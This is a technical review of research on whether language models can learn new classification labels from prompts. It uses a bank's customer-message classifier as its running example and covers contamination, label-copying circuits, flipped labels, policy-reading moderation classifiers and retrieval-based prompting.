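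They then added reworded copies of some test items from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, to the training data at a realistic rate of 4 in 10,000. This raised scores on other MuSR items by 10 to 11 percentage points. Contamination can therefore raise a model's scores even on test items that were absent from its training data. These experiments covered reasoning and code, so the effect on a benchmark like BANKING77 could be larger or smaller.

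Detecting contamination in a finished model is also difficult. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on models that had seen some test items a known number of times. The detectors' AUROC was 52% to 56%, close to chance, for items seen once, and at least 97% for items seen 64 times or more.

They propose that developers plant some test items in the training data on purpose, use them to calibrate a detector, and then correct the benchmark score. One version of the correction replaces each result with:

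```
p(seen in training) × p(correct if not seen)
+ (1 − p(seen in training)) × observed result
```

The observed result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model answers an item correctly, but there is an 80% chance that it saw the item in training and a 50% chance that it would have been right without having seen it. The item counts as 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 of a correct answer. Outside researchers can't use this method on a commercial model, because only its developer can plant the items.

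Researchers often have to rely on suspiciously high scores as evidence that a model has seen the test data. *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026) reports near-perfect zero-shot accuracy at recognising what speakers want, and its authors suspect that the models had trained on the test data. Accuracy alone can't confirm this, because a strong model might do just as well without having seen the data.

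Deußer and colleagues looked for more specific signs of memorisation after Jev did surprisingly well on calculation questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. Jev's accuracy was still 94.3% when they moved the answers to different letters, so it had not just memorised the letters. Its accuracy fell to 31.5% when they hid the questions, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so it could not infer the answers from the options alone. But Jev might still have memorised the questions together with their answers. The researchers say the decisive test would be to change the questions, for example by using different numbers, and they advise caution about Jev's results on other long-established English benchmarks. The bank can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing a model on its own recent messages, if nobody has published them or sent them to the model's developer.

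## How examples in a prompt can add a class

If a prompt contains a few labelled crypto messages, a language model can give later crypto messages the same label, even when the label is a made-up word. It does this largely by finding the examples that most resemble the new message and copying their label.

### From example to answer

Most language models are transformers, neural networks whose layers contain many attention heads. At each position in a text, an attention head scores the earlier positions, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and collects information from each position in proportion to its weight.

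An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. If "Mrs Okonkwo" appears in a text and "Mrs" appears again later, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Okonkwo" next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that these heads account for most in-context learning in large transformers, though they described their evidence as preliminary and indirect.

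Exact matching isn't enough for the bank, because customers rarely repeat each other word for word. Suppose a prompt gives crypto withdrawals the nonsense label "vint":

```
Message: I can't find my card anywhere. Class: lost card
Message: My bitcoin hasn't reached my wallet. Class: vint
Message: I think I left my card on the bus. Class: lost card
Message: When will my coins leave the exchange? Class: vint
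Message: I moved my ether out an hour ago and it isn't there yet. Class:
```

The last message shares few words with the other crypto messages, so the model has to match it by topic. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three models with 3 to 4 billion weights handle prompts like this one:

1. In the middle layers, about twenty attention heads copy the class of each message to the position of its label. The position of the first "vint" then holds both the label and the fact that the message before it was about crypto.
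2. At the end of the prompt, the model works out the class of the new message.
3. In the upper layers, about ninety heads compare that class with the class stored at each label, and attend most to the labels that match.
4. These heads collect the matching label, which raises its probability as the next token.

Suppose one of the heads in step 3 gives a score of 2 to each matching label, 0 to each other label, and 1 to the first token of the prompt, where heads put attention they don't otherwise use. Ignoring all other positions, the two "vint" labels together get a weight of

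```
2 × exp(2) ÷ [2 × exp(2) + 2 × exp(0) + exp(1)] = 14.78 ÷ 19.50 ≈ 0.76
```

The two "lost card" labels get about 0.10 and the first token about 0.14. The head therefore mostly copies "vint", a word with no connection to crypto before this prompt.

Gao and Gao tested this account by editing prompts and measuring how strongly the model preferred the right label. They measured this preference as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two labels' probabilities, so a value of 2 means odds of about 7 to 1. In one test, replacing an example's sentence with one from the other class, while keeping its label, lowered the preference by 2.87. Using a different sentence from the same class changed it by only 0.08, so the preference depended on the sentence's class and hardly at all on its wording.

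The models also did better with more examples. They gave the right label only about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60% to 80% of the time with two, and 96% with six. The main reason is a signal that indicates whether any label in the prompt has appeared twice. Without a repeated label, the heads in step 3 attend mostly to the first token and copy very little. But the models could retrieve a label that appeared once as long as the other labels in the prompt appeared more often. A single crypto example might therefore be enough in a prompt with several examples of each known class.

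Gao and Gao suggest that models develop this signal because copying a label would be a mistake in most ordinary text. They support this with experiments on very small transformers trained from scratch, where the signal appeared only when the training data made copying unreliable in prompts without repeated labels.

The models never learned some classes, however many examples the prompt contained. They could not learn to sort words by their third letter, for instance, because they did not represent that property in a form the later steps could use. When the researchers inserted the missing class information at the label positions by hand, accuracy on such tasks rose from 50% to 71%. So the copying steps could work, but the model had not first told the classes apart.

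The study covers short sentences, mostly two classes and at most twelve examples. Larger models and longer prompts may work differently.

### How the shown labels limit the answer

Labels in a prompt also indicate which answers are possible. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that induction heads mainly make this set of labels available and do less to favour the correct one. This fits Gao and Gao's account, in which the model needs heads that match on class, not exact tokens, to choose among the labels.

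The effect can be very strong. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave models eight short descriptions of animals, each labeled with one of five nonsense words chosen at random, and then a description of a dog. The labels followed no rule, so a person might ignore them and answer "dog". Four models instead put 42% to 67% of their probability on the five nonsense words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

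Ordinary words had the same effect. When all eight examples carried the label "cat", six models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights each recognised at most 12% of dog descriptions. Replacing one "cat" example with a "dog" example raised the share that Qwen3-8B recognised from 0% to 42%.

These were base models, which have been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. Instruction-tuned models showed the same problem when they received the bare prompt. In one of them, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, putting the prompt in chat format reduced the gap between one-label and balanced prompts to 18 percentage points.

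### Recognising a task or learning a mapping

A model could do well on a prompt with examples for two different reasons. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call them task recognition and task learning.

In task recognition, the examples only show the model which familiar task it faces, and it then relies on what it learned in pretraining. It uses the example inputs and the set of labels but ignores which label goes with which input:

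```
p(label | new input, input-label pairs) = p(label | new input, inputs, labels)
```

Shuffling the labels among the examples would therefore make no difference. In task learning, the model picks up the mapping from inputs to labels, so it matters which label goes with which input.

The two make different predictions for a new class. If the bank's examples carry the label "crypto withdrawal", task recognition may be enough, because the label describes the messages. If the label is "vint", task recognition gives the model no basis for linking it to crypto messages rather than lost cards, so a model that labels these messages correctly must be using the pairs of messages and labels in the examples.

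Pan and colleagues tested task recognition and task learning on 16 classification datasets with the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT model families. To isolate task recognition, they gave the examples random labels. To isolate task learning, they replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and removed any description of the task. They also reassigned these symbols to the classes for each test input, because even a symbol can have associations. For example, the models tended to treat "0" as negative.

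With random labels, accuracy was above chance but hardly changed with model size or the number of examples. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, beat guessing by about 10 percentage points with eight examples. With meaningless labels, small models did poorly, while larger ones improved with more examples. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 examples to match their accuracy with ordinary labels.

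Task learning no longer requires models as large as the largest GPT-3, at least for simple classes, since the models Gao and Gao studied are far smaller.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that task recognition and task learning may be less distinct than they seem. A model that learns to use a meaningless label may be matching the examples to a concept it already has. In that case, they say, task learning would be an advanced form of task recognition.

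### Classes that were absent from all training

Outsiders can rarely confirm that a class was missing from a commercial language model's pretraining data. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* by training small transformers from scratch. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each.

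Each training sequence contained eight images of characters with their labels, followed by one more image for the model to label. In the standard set-up, each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could succeed by memorising the labels. When the character to be labelled also appeared among the eight examples, the model could instead use the label given there.

At test time, the sequence contained four drawings of each of two characters that the model had never seen. The researchers randomly labelled one character 0 and the other 1. Memorised labels were useless, so a model could do better than chance only by using the examples. The researchers compared only the model's outputs for 0 and 1, so chance was 50%.

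Transformers could do this, but only after training on suitable data. Two properties were essential:

- The training data had to be "bursty", meaning that a character often appeared several times in the same sequence. In the bursty sequences, the final character appeared three times among the eight examples. A second character also appeared three times, so that giving the most common label would not work.
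- There had to be many classes, each of them rare. In-context learning improved as the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,600. It improved again with 12,800 classes, which the researchers made by rotating and flipping the images.

Both properties make memorising less useful and looking back more useful. Giving each character several possible labels, with only one in use in any sequence, helped in the same way, as did using more varied drawings of each character. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) also found, with artificial data, that a larger number of rare classes led to stronger in-context learning.

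Natural language has these properties. A person's name may be rare overall but appear ten times in one article, and the meaning of a word such as "bank" depends on context. This may explain why language models learn from prompts even though nobody designed their pretraining for that purpose.

In most of the experiments, a model that was good at using examples was bad at using labels learned in training. Chan and colleagues found that a model could do both when a few classes were common and most were rare. This worked best when a class's frequency was proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so that the second most common class appeared half as often as the first. Word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow this pattern. Architecture mattered too, since recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, never beat chance on the unseen characters when trained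 on the same data.

The experiment shows that a transformer can use a class that was missing from all its training data, but not that it can use a new label, because 0 and 1 had been the labels of other characters in training. Chan and colleagues point out that this probably made the test harder, since the model had to override those earlier associations.

### The case that it is only retrieval

Wang and colleagues argue that a model can handle meaningless labels just by copying from similar examples. They first tested this idea on small transformers that they trained themselves.

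The first task was pure retrieval. Each input was one of five tokens, and its label was the token a fixed number of places later in a numbered list. With a shift of 100, for example, token 3 had the label 103. The shift changed from one sequence to the next, so the model had to find the same input earlier in the sequence and copy what followed. Models trained on a wider range of shifts were better at copying tokens that had never been labels in training. The ability to retrieve a new label can therefore come from training on many other labels.

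The second task was closer to classification. The model had to calculate a score from the input with a linear rule, and inputs with similar scores shared a label. This stands in for first deciding whether a review is positive, then looking up that "foo" means positive. Again, only the model trained with the widest range of labels did well with unseen labels.

The researchers then changed the rule from linear to quadratic at test time. The models failed, even though the correct label was usually in the sequence to copy. Training with more labels did not help. The models could copy an unfamiliar label only when they already had a suitable way to decide which examples were similar.

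A test on Llama-3-8B, a language model from 2024, gave a similar result. The researchers used a random mathematical rule to assign words to ten classes, each with its own word as a label. The model's accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. It did much better when the prompt repeated the same ten word-label pairs, so that the model only had to retrieve an exact match. A GPT-2 model learned the rule when the researchers trained it on the task, so the rule was not too hard for a transformer.

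Given these results, success with labels like "foo" and "bar" does not show that a model has learned a new way of telling inputs apart. A model may still be able to add a new class, and Wang and colleagues say they are not claiming that in-context learning fails on new instances of a familiar kind of task. Recognizing messages about crypto withdrawals is such an instance, because a model that has read about cryptocurrency can probably tell them from reports of lost cards, whereas a random rule over words is much further from anything in pretraining.

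Examples can also show the model which familiar distinction to use. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues wrote sentences that could be sorted by sentiment, type or location, and gave the classes labels such as "RqF". With more examples, the model's answers increasingly followed the distinction the examples used. The bank could use examples to show that it wants messages sorted by topic rather than by how angry the customer is.

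### When the label already has a meaning

Unlike "vint", a real label usually has a meaning that can conflict with the examples. Researchers often test how far examples can override that meaning by flipping the labels, such as marking positive reviews "negative" and negative ones "positive". Following flipped labels is harder than learning a new class called "crypto withdrawal", where the name and the examples agree. It is closer to learning a label when a company uses an ordinary word in an unusual sense.

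In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues compared models of different sizes on seven tasks, usually with 16 examples per class. They flipped the labels in the prompt but scored the answers against the true ones, so a model that followed the prompt would score below 50%. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7%, so the model followed the flipped labels most of the time. Small models barely changed their answers, and the accuracy of even the largest GPT-3 model fell only to about chance.

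Small models also lost much more accuracy than large ones when "foo" and "bar" replaced the ordinary labels. On two of the harder tasks, recognising hate speech and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, two earlier models in OpenAI's Codex family were near chance, while code-davinci-002 scored above 80%.

Instruction tuning made Google's PaLM models better at using "foo" and "bar" as labels, by 9.6 percentage points for the smallest model. But it also made them less likely to follow flipped labels. The tuned models never scored clearly below 50%, while the original models scored as low as 31%.

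*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) examines models' probabilities as well as their answers. It tests LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models with every number of examples that fits in the prompt.

With flipped labels, the models followed the prompt more often than chance, but they were less certain than with ordinary labels. For example, a model might give a flipped label a probability of 0.7 where it would have given the ordinary one 0.95. This gap levelled off with more examples and did not look likely to close. Telling the model that the labels were flipped helped at first, but made no difference once there were many examples. Labels such as "A" and "B" were easier to learn than flipped labels and harder than ordinary ones.

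Kossen and colleagues conclude that examples can't fully override what a model learned in pretraining, and they dispute Jerry Wei and colleagues' claim that large models can override it. Part of the disagreement comes from what each group measured, because a model can change most of its answers, as text-davinci-002 did, and still be less sure of them. The two groups also disagree about small models, which did respond to flipped labels in Kossen and colleagues' experiments.

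The same study contains one of the best tests of a new class. Two of the researchers gave models labelled examples of private messages they had sent each other, then asked the models to identify the writer of other messages. None of these messages could have been in the pretraining data. Every model but one beat guessing, and larger models did better. Wang and colleagues reply that the models may have met other authorship tasks in pretraining. They may have, but the models still had to learn these two writers' styles from the prompt.

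The order of the examples also mattered. Kossen and colleagues switched from ordinary to flipped labels partway through a prompt, or the other way round. After equal numbers of examples with each labelling, the models favoured whichever came last. If a bank changes what a label means, examples with the old meaning could therefore do more harm at the end of the prompt than at the start.

### Flipped labels in newer models

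Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights on eight classification tasks, with one to eight examples in the prompt, and concluded that models of this size cannot learn flipped labels. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. A positive review's flipped label is "negative", and no answer can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model, including one that followed the flipped labels perfectly.

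The share of answers that match the flipped labels is more informative. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight examples, it was 52.6% on SST-2 and 51.6% on IMDB, two sets of film reviews. Without examples, the model had classified more than 90% of the reviews in each set correctly. The eight flipped examples changed many of its answers but did not make it follow the new labelling reliably. On AG News, which has four topics, 20.8% of answers matched the flipped labels and 43.9% were still correct.

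More examples might have changed this result. Accuracy on the two sentiment tasks fell by 5 to 10 percentage points with one flipped example and by more than 40 with eight, the most Krishna Kumar tested. Jerry Wei and colleagues used 32 examples for a two-class task. Kumar also began each prompt with an instruction to classify the review as positive or negative, which contradicted the flipped examples.

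Gao and Gao separated the effect of the examples from the effect of the label's meaning. They used prompts with twelve examples and measured the model's preference for the label that the examples supported, first with ordinary labels and then with the same labels swapped. With ordinary labels, the examples and the meaning push in the same direction. With swapped labels, they push in opposite directions. So

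```
effect of examples = (preference with ordinary labels + preference with swapped labels) ÷ 2
effect of meaning  = (preference with ordinary labels − preference with swapped labels) ÷ 2
```

The results for four Qwen3 base models were:

| Weights | Ordinary labels | Swapped labels | Effect of examples | Effect of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
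| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

In the smallest model, the two effects cancel out. Both grow with model size, but the effect of examples grows faster, and in the largest model the odds favor the swapped label by about 3 to 1. In the instruction-tuned version of the 4-billion-parameter model, both effects are about two and a half times as large as in the base model, and their ratio is nearly the same.

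Experiments with larger models support the same conclusion, although they test something slightly different. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested models with 31 and 32 billion weights on images that conflict with general knowledge, as a picture of a five-legged dog would. The models often gave the correct count a probability near zero without examples, but did substantially better with 16 examples.

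Examples alone are not always enough. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) flipped "yes" and "no" in a task about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. Prompting did very badly, while fine-tuning worked much better. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models of 2025, on a harder task where the prompt contained an unfamiliar structure. Most of the models did reasonably well when the prompt described the structure explicitly, but they had more trouble using a structure they had to infer.

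Nobody appears to have published a test of nonsense or flipped labels on the strongest models of late 2026. The trend with size suggests that these models would follow such labels more reliably than the models above.

The bank's simplest precaution is to choose a label that describes the class. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) compared ordinary, inverted and meaningless labels for detecting illicit promotion. In some of its tests, the inverted and meaningless labels worked as well as the ordinary ones with enough examples. In others, the ordinary labels worked much better than the meaningless ones at every number of examples.

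### Whether retrieval counts as learning a class

One view is that retrieval is a valid way to learn a class. Nearest-neighbour classification, a standard machine-learning method, works in much the same way. Without the prompt, a language model would have no reason to label a message about ether "vint", but with it, the model can apply the label to new messages that share few words with the examples. In the Omniglot experiments, even the classes were missing from the training data.

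The opposing view is that the model has learned only a name for something it could already recognise. The examples connect "vint" with crypto messages, but the ability to tell those messages from reports of lost cards came from pretraining. When that ability is missing, as with a word's third letter or a random rule, adding examples to the prompt may not help. Ordinary training can, as it did when GPT-2 learned the random rule. The link between "vint" and crypto messages also lasts only while the examples stay in the prompt.

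The first view is more useful for open-set label shift, because the bank needs correct labels for its messages, wherever the model's measure of similarity comes from. The second view helps predict which new classes will be hard to add. Crypto withdrawals should be fairly easy to add. A class defined by an internal rule, such as transfers whose reference number ends in certain digits, could be much harder to learn from examples alone.

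The bank can check how much its examples contribute by replacing the name "crypto withdrawal" with "vint" and measuring accuracy again. If accuracy barely changes, the examples are enough to teach the label. If it drops sharply, the model was relying on the name, and the bank should focus more on wording the label well than on collecting more examples.

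## Accuracy when the prompt describes or shows the new class

Once the bank's staff know about crypto withdrawals, they can add the class to the prompt with a definition, labelled messages, or both. Writing a definition is quicker because nobody has to find and label examples.

### Classifying from a written definition

The obvious method is to list the classes with their definitions and ask the model which one fits. Kumar, Park and Tsvetkov (2023), in *GEN-Z*, turned the question around. They gave the model a description of a class and measured how likely the model was to continue with the message:

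```
score of a class = average of p(message | description), over several wordings of the description
```

Suppose a language model assigns a message a probability of e⁻⁴² after "This message to a bank is about a crypto withdrawal" and e⁻⁴⁷ after the same sentence about a failed transfer. The first probability is about 148 times the second, so the method chooses "crypto withdrawal". Adding a class only requires writing another description. However, the method treats all classes as equally common, so the bank would need to multiply each probability by the class's share of messages.

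With GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the method had an average F1 score of 77.0 across the four news topics of AG News, compared with 34.8 for asking directly for the label with one description per class. On the film reviews of SST-2 it scored 91.7, compared with 94.0 for the best method that used 8 or 16 labelled examples. The models had no labelled data for these tasks, but news topics and film reviews are common in pretraining data. Kumar and colleagues compared their method with other prompting methods, not with trained classifiers.

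### Safety classifiers that read a policy

Content moderation is a practical test of this approach because new classes appear all the time. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) describes platforms with hundreds of policies that change continuously, and new policies start with few labelled examples. *Case as Judge* (2026) points out that a policy change can add a label or move the boundary of an existing one. Only adding a label fits open-set label shift, since a change such as widening the definition of harassment alters a known class. A classifier that reads the current policy could in principle handle both kinds of change.

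Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built an early classifier of this kind, Llama Guard, at Meta. They collected 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, covering six categories of harm as well as safe content, and fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on three quarters of them. Each input contained a numbered list of categories with descriptions, followed by a conversation. The model answered "safe" or "unsafe" and gave the numbers of any violated categories. To make it rely on the list, the researchers sometimes removed the violated categories and changed the correct answer to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers.

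They then tested it on a dataset from OpenAI with different categories. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect:

| Classifier | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard with its own policy | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard with the new categories described | 0.847 |
| Llama Guard with descriptions and 2 to 4 examples per category | 0.872 |
| OpenAI's classifier, trained on similar data | 0.856 |

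With examples in the prompt, Llama Guard did slightly better than the trained classifier at separating safe from unsafe content. It did almost as well with the wrong policy, so this result is little evidence of whether it could recognise a new category. Some of the categories, such as harassment, had no specific guidance in its original policy, but a model pretrained on web text would already have seen harassment. Scores for individual categories were lower, partly because Llama Guard's own policy did not separate hate from violence in the way OpenAI's did.

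*LPG* (2026), however, classifies the later Llama Guard 3 as a fixed-category model that cannot adapt to custom policies.

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models trained to reason from whatever policy a developer supplies. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports their accuracy when labeling content under several policies at once, counting an answer as correct only if it was right for every policy. The larger model was right on 46.3% of inputs, compared with 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, a general reasoning model, and 32.5% for gpt-oss-120b, the model it was built from. Under this scoring rule, a model that was right 90% of the time on each of five policies would score about 59% if its errors were independent.

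OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can do better, but gives no figures. Reading a policy also takes more time and computing power, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to decide which content its own policy-reading model should check. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI recommends the models to developers who have too few examples to train a good classifier for each risk. A platform facing a new kind of harm usually has too few. OpenAI does not say whether the test policies also appeared in training, so these scores may not show how the models handle new policies.

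*Summarize, Judge, Refine* proposes a compromise for images and video. One model writes a text summary of the content, and a second model applies the policy to the summary. A new policy still requires training, but only for the second model, which handles only text and takes less compute to train.

### Policies that were not in the training data

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested familiar and unfamiliar policies separately in *PolicyShiftGuard*. They paired each of 265 images with several policies, each a set of rules, and the model had to decide whether the image broke any rule in the policy. For example, a medical site might allow nudity that a family site would block, so a model that only recognises nudity will get one of the two wrong. Always giving the same answer would score about 50%.

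The researchers trained their own classifier, PolicyShiftGuard, on labelled examples. The table shows accuracy on policies of the kind used in that training and on policies held out of it:

| Classifier | Familiar policies | Held-out policies |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard, 7 billion weights | 86.3% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6% | 68.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.1% | 53.5% |
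| Llama Guard 4 | 52.0% | 50.7% |
| People | 88.0% | 90.0% |

Training gave PolicyShiftGuard a lead of 16 percentage points over Gemini 3 Flash on familiar policies, but Gemini was about 8 points ahead on held-out ones. A stricter measure gives credit only when a model handles the same image correctly under both a policy that blocks it and one that allows it. On that measure, PolicyShiftGuard led on held-out policies, 70.4 to 55.9. Only the rules were new in this test, since weapons, nudity and the other risks would have appeared in all the models' pretraining data.

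Accuracy also depends on whether a new policy forbids more or allows more. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model, was right 73.8% of the time when a policy allowed content that is normally forbidden, but only 38.0% of the time when a policy forbade content that is normally allowed. A classifier trained to follow policies did about the same when the policy allowed more (72.2%) and better when it forbade more (57.0%). A new category of harm is usually the harder case, because it means forbidding content that used to be allowed.

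### Classes built from invented concepts

A model can apply a new rule about weapons partly because it already knows what weapons are. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) removes this advantage in some of its policies by using fictional concepts that the prompt defines. It pairs each of 1,000 conversations with three policies. The first has about 16 independent rules, the second adds exceptions and conditions, and the third has a similar structure but uses the fictional concepts. The model must list exactly the rules that the conversation breaks, usually about six.

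| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With fictional concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, judging one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The last column makes the models look worse than they are, because one wrong rule makes the whole answer wrong. Another measure takes every rule that the model or the answer key listed as broken and gives the percentage that only one of them listed. For GPT-5.5 this was 10.3% with independent rules and 30.8% with fictional concepts. The answer key itself comes from a majority vote of language models, and experts checked only a sample. The fictional policies have 33 rules on average, so if 1% of the key's labels were wrong, about 28% of these policies would have at least one wrong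 label.

The fictional policies are also longer than the others, but length doesn't explain the whole drop. When gpt-oss-safeguard-120b judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already picked out, exceptions and conditions hardly lowered its score, but fictional concepts still did. More reasoning helped most on the fictional policies. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to the highest setting improved its score on them by 14.5 points, on a measure that also credits near matches, but made little difference on policies with independent rules. The comparison didn't include a classifier trained on labelled examples of these rules, so the gap between reading a definition and training on the class is unknown.

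*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can learn more complicated material from a prompt. Experts wrote 500 documents with content that is absent or rare in pretraining data, such as the legal system of a fictional country, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Without the documents, the one model the researchers checked solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so prior knowledge was of little use. With the documents, ten leading models of 2025 solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

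Most of these tasks are not classification, and there was no trained model for comparison. The scoring is strict here too, because an answer must satisfy every item on a checklist, which has about 17 items on average. If the items were independent, a model that met each one 92% of the time would pass a 17-item checklist only about 24% of the time. A model can therefore score low even if it learned a good deal from the document.

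The models scored about 6 percentage points lower when they had to work out a pattern from data, or act within a simulated environment, than when the document stated the rules or procedures. If the bank's staff can state the rule for a class, they should probably write it down, even if they also provide examples.

Stating the rule does not guarantee that a model will use it. Among GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55% ignored something in the document and 61% misapplied something, and many did both. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) found that 95.5% of the requirements it examined had a source in the task or its document. It also tested twelve methods for helping models use such material, and they improved little on putting the full document in the prompt. *CLBench-V* (2026) extends this kind of test to images, charts and scanned documents. It divides its tasks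 into three levels so that researchers can distinguish failures to find information from failures to learn a new concept.

### Showing examples when there are many classes

A developer can keep a collection of labelled examples and update it instead of rewriting a definition. *Case as Judge* applies this to moderation with a library of cases. When the policy changes, the operators update the library without changing the models.

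Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau (2023), in *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels*, measured how well such an approach works on customer requests. They used BANKING77 and two similar datasets, HWU64 and CLINC150, with 64 and 150 classes. At the time, a prompt had room for only about 110 examples, which is not even one for each class in CLINC150. They therefore chose different examples for each message:

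1. A small network turns the message and all the stored examples into vectors.
2. The program puts the most similar examples, usually 20, into the prompt with their labels.
3. The language model writes a label for the message.
4. If the label is not on the list, the program replaces it with the most similar label that is.

To add crypto withdrawals, the bank would only have to store some labelled examples. The table gives accuracy with ten stored examples per class:

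| Method | BANKING77 | HWU64 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the label of the most similar example | 85.4% | 75.5% | 84.8% |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned on the same examples | 88.4% | 86.9% | 95.1% |
| Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, 20 examples in the prompt | 89.5% | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, as many examples as fit | 92.1% | 91.7% | 98.2% |

The larger Llama 2 model beat the fine-tuned classifier on all three datasets. On BANKING77, the gap was wider with five examples per class, at 89.0% to 81.5%, which is encouraging because a new class has few examples at first. The trained classifier catches up when labels are plentiful. Casanueva and colleagues trained one on the full BANKING77 training set, and it reached about 94%.

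Much of the accuracy comes from finding similar examples, before the language model reads anything. On BANKING77, copying the nearest example's label was already right 85.4% of the time, so the large model added less than 7 percentage points. It added about 16 points on HWU64.

Nobody had trained the language models specifically on these classes, but lost cards and failed transfers are familiar topics, and the datasets were public before Llama 2 came out. The experiment also gave every class the same number of examples. A bank that adds a crypto class might have five messages about crypto and hundreds about failed transfers. The search could then fill the prompt with examples of failed transfers and leave out the new class.

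Something similar happened in a fourth dataset, GoEmotions, a set of online comments labeled by emotion, with "neutral" as one of the classes. For neutral comments, "neutral" was among the three most frequent classes in the retrieved examples only 9% of the time. Neutral comments can be about anything, so they don't particularly resemble each other. A mixed "other" class at the bank would probably cause the same difficulty.

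### What the examples contribute

Milios and colleagues changed the prompts in three ways to find out what the models were using:

- They replaced the class names with "Class 1", "Class 2" and so on. Accuracy fell on HWU64, but the models could still do the task and still improved with more examples. On GoEmotions the loss was much greater.
- They shuffled the labels among the examples. This did the most damage on HWU64, and more examples made it worse. The larger model lost more than the smaller one, which suggests that it was trying harder to follow the wrong labels. Even so, both stayed well above chance.
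- They swapped the retrieved examples for less similar ones from the same classes. Accuracy fell on HWU64 and barely changed on GoEmotions.

So for requests like the bank's, a correct label and a similar example both matter, and a meaningful name helps.

Putting the most similar example last, next to the new message, also worked better than putting it first. On BANKING77, this raised accuracy from 73.6% to 85.7% for OPT-13B, a weaker model, and from 88.1% to 90.7% for a Llama model with 65 billion weights. Measuring similarity by shared words instead of with the network lowered the smaller Llama 2 model's accuracy on BANKING77 from 89.5% to 84.9%.

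### Long lists and long prompts

Retrieval also helps by shortening the list of possible answers. In *Mitigating Boundary Ambiguity and Inherent Bias for Text Classification*, Lu, Tian and colleagues (2024) gave models class names without examples and varied the number of classes. GPT-3.5-turbo was 94.3% accurate with two classes but only 32.5% accurate with 60. Accuracy also fell when the classes were similar to each other. Adding a class to a long list can therefore make the existing classes harder to tell apart, especially if the new class resembles one of them.

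Lu and colleagues' remedy was to have the model cut the list to a few candidates and then compare these two at a time, using labelled examples of both. On difficult messages from BANKING77, this raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy from 30.8% with the full list and no examples to 61.8%. The first step limits accuracy because it kept the right class among five candidates only about 77% to 80% of the time, and the second step can't recover a dropped class. These figures are not comparable with the trained classifier's 94%, because the tests used difficult selections from each dataset.

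Longer prompts did not help every model in these older experiments. When Milios and colleagues doubled the prompt length for two Llama 2 models, the larger model's accuracy on BANKING77 rose from 90.6% to 92.1%, while the smaller model's stayed at about 89.5%.

Current models accept far longer prompts and are much stronger than GPT-3.5-turbo or Llama 2, so the old figures are a poor guide to how many classes current models can handle. Long inputs were still a problem for the leading models of 2025. In tests by Dou and colleagues, every model for which they report the trend solved fewer tasks as the input grew, and Claude Opus 4.5 declined most steeply. The tasks with long documents may also have been harder in other ways.

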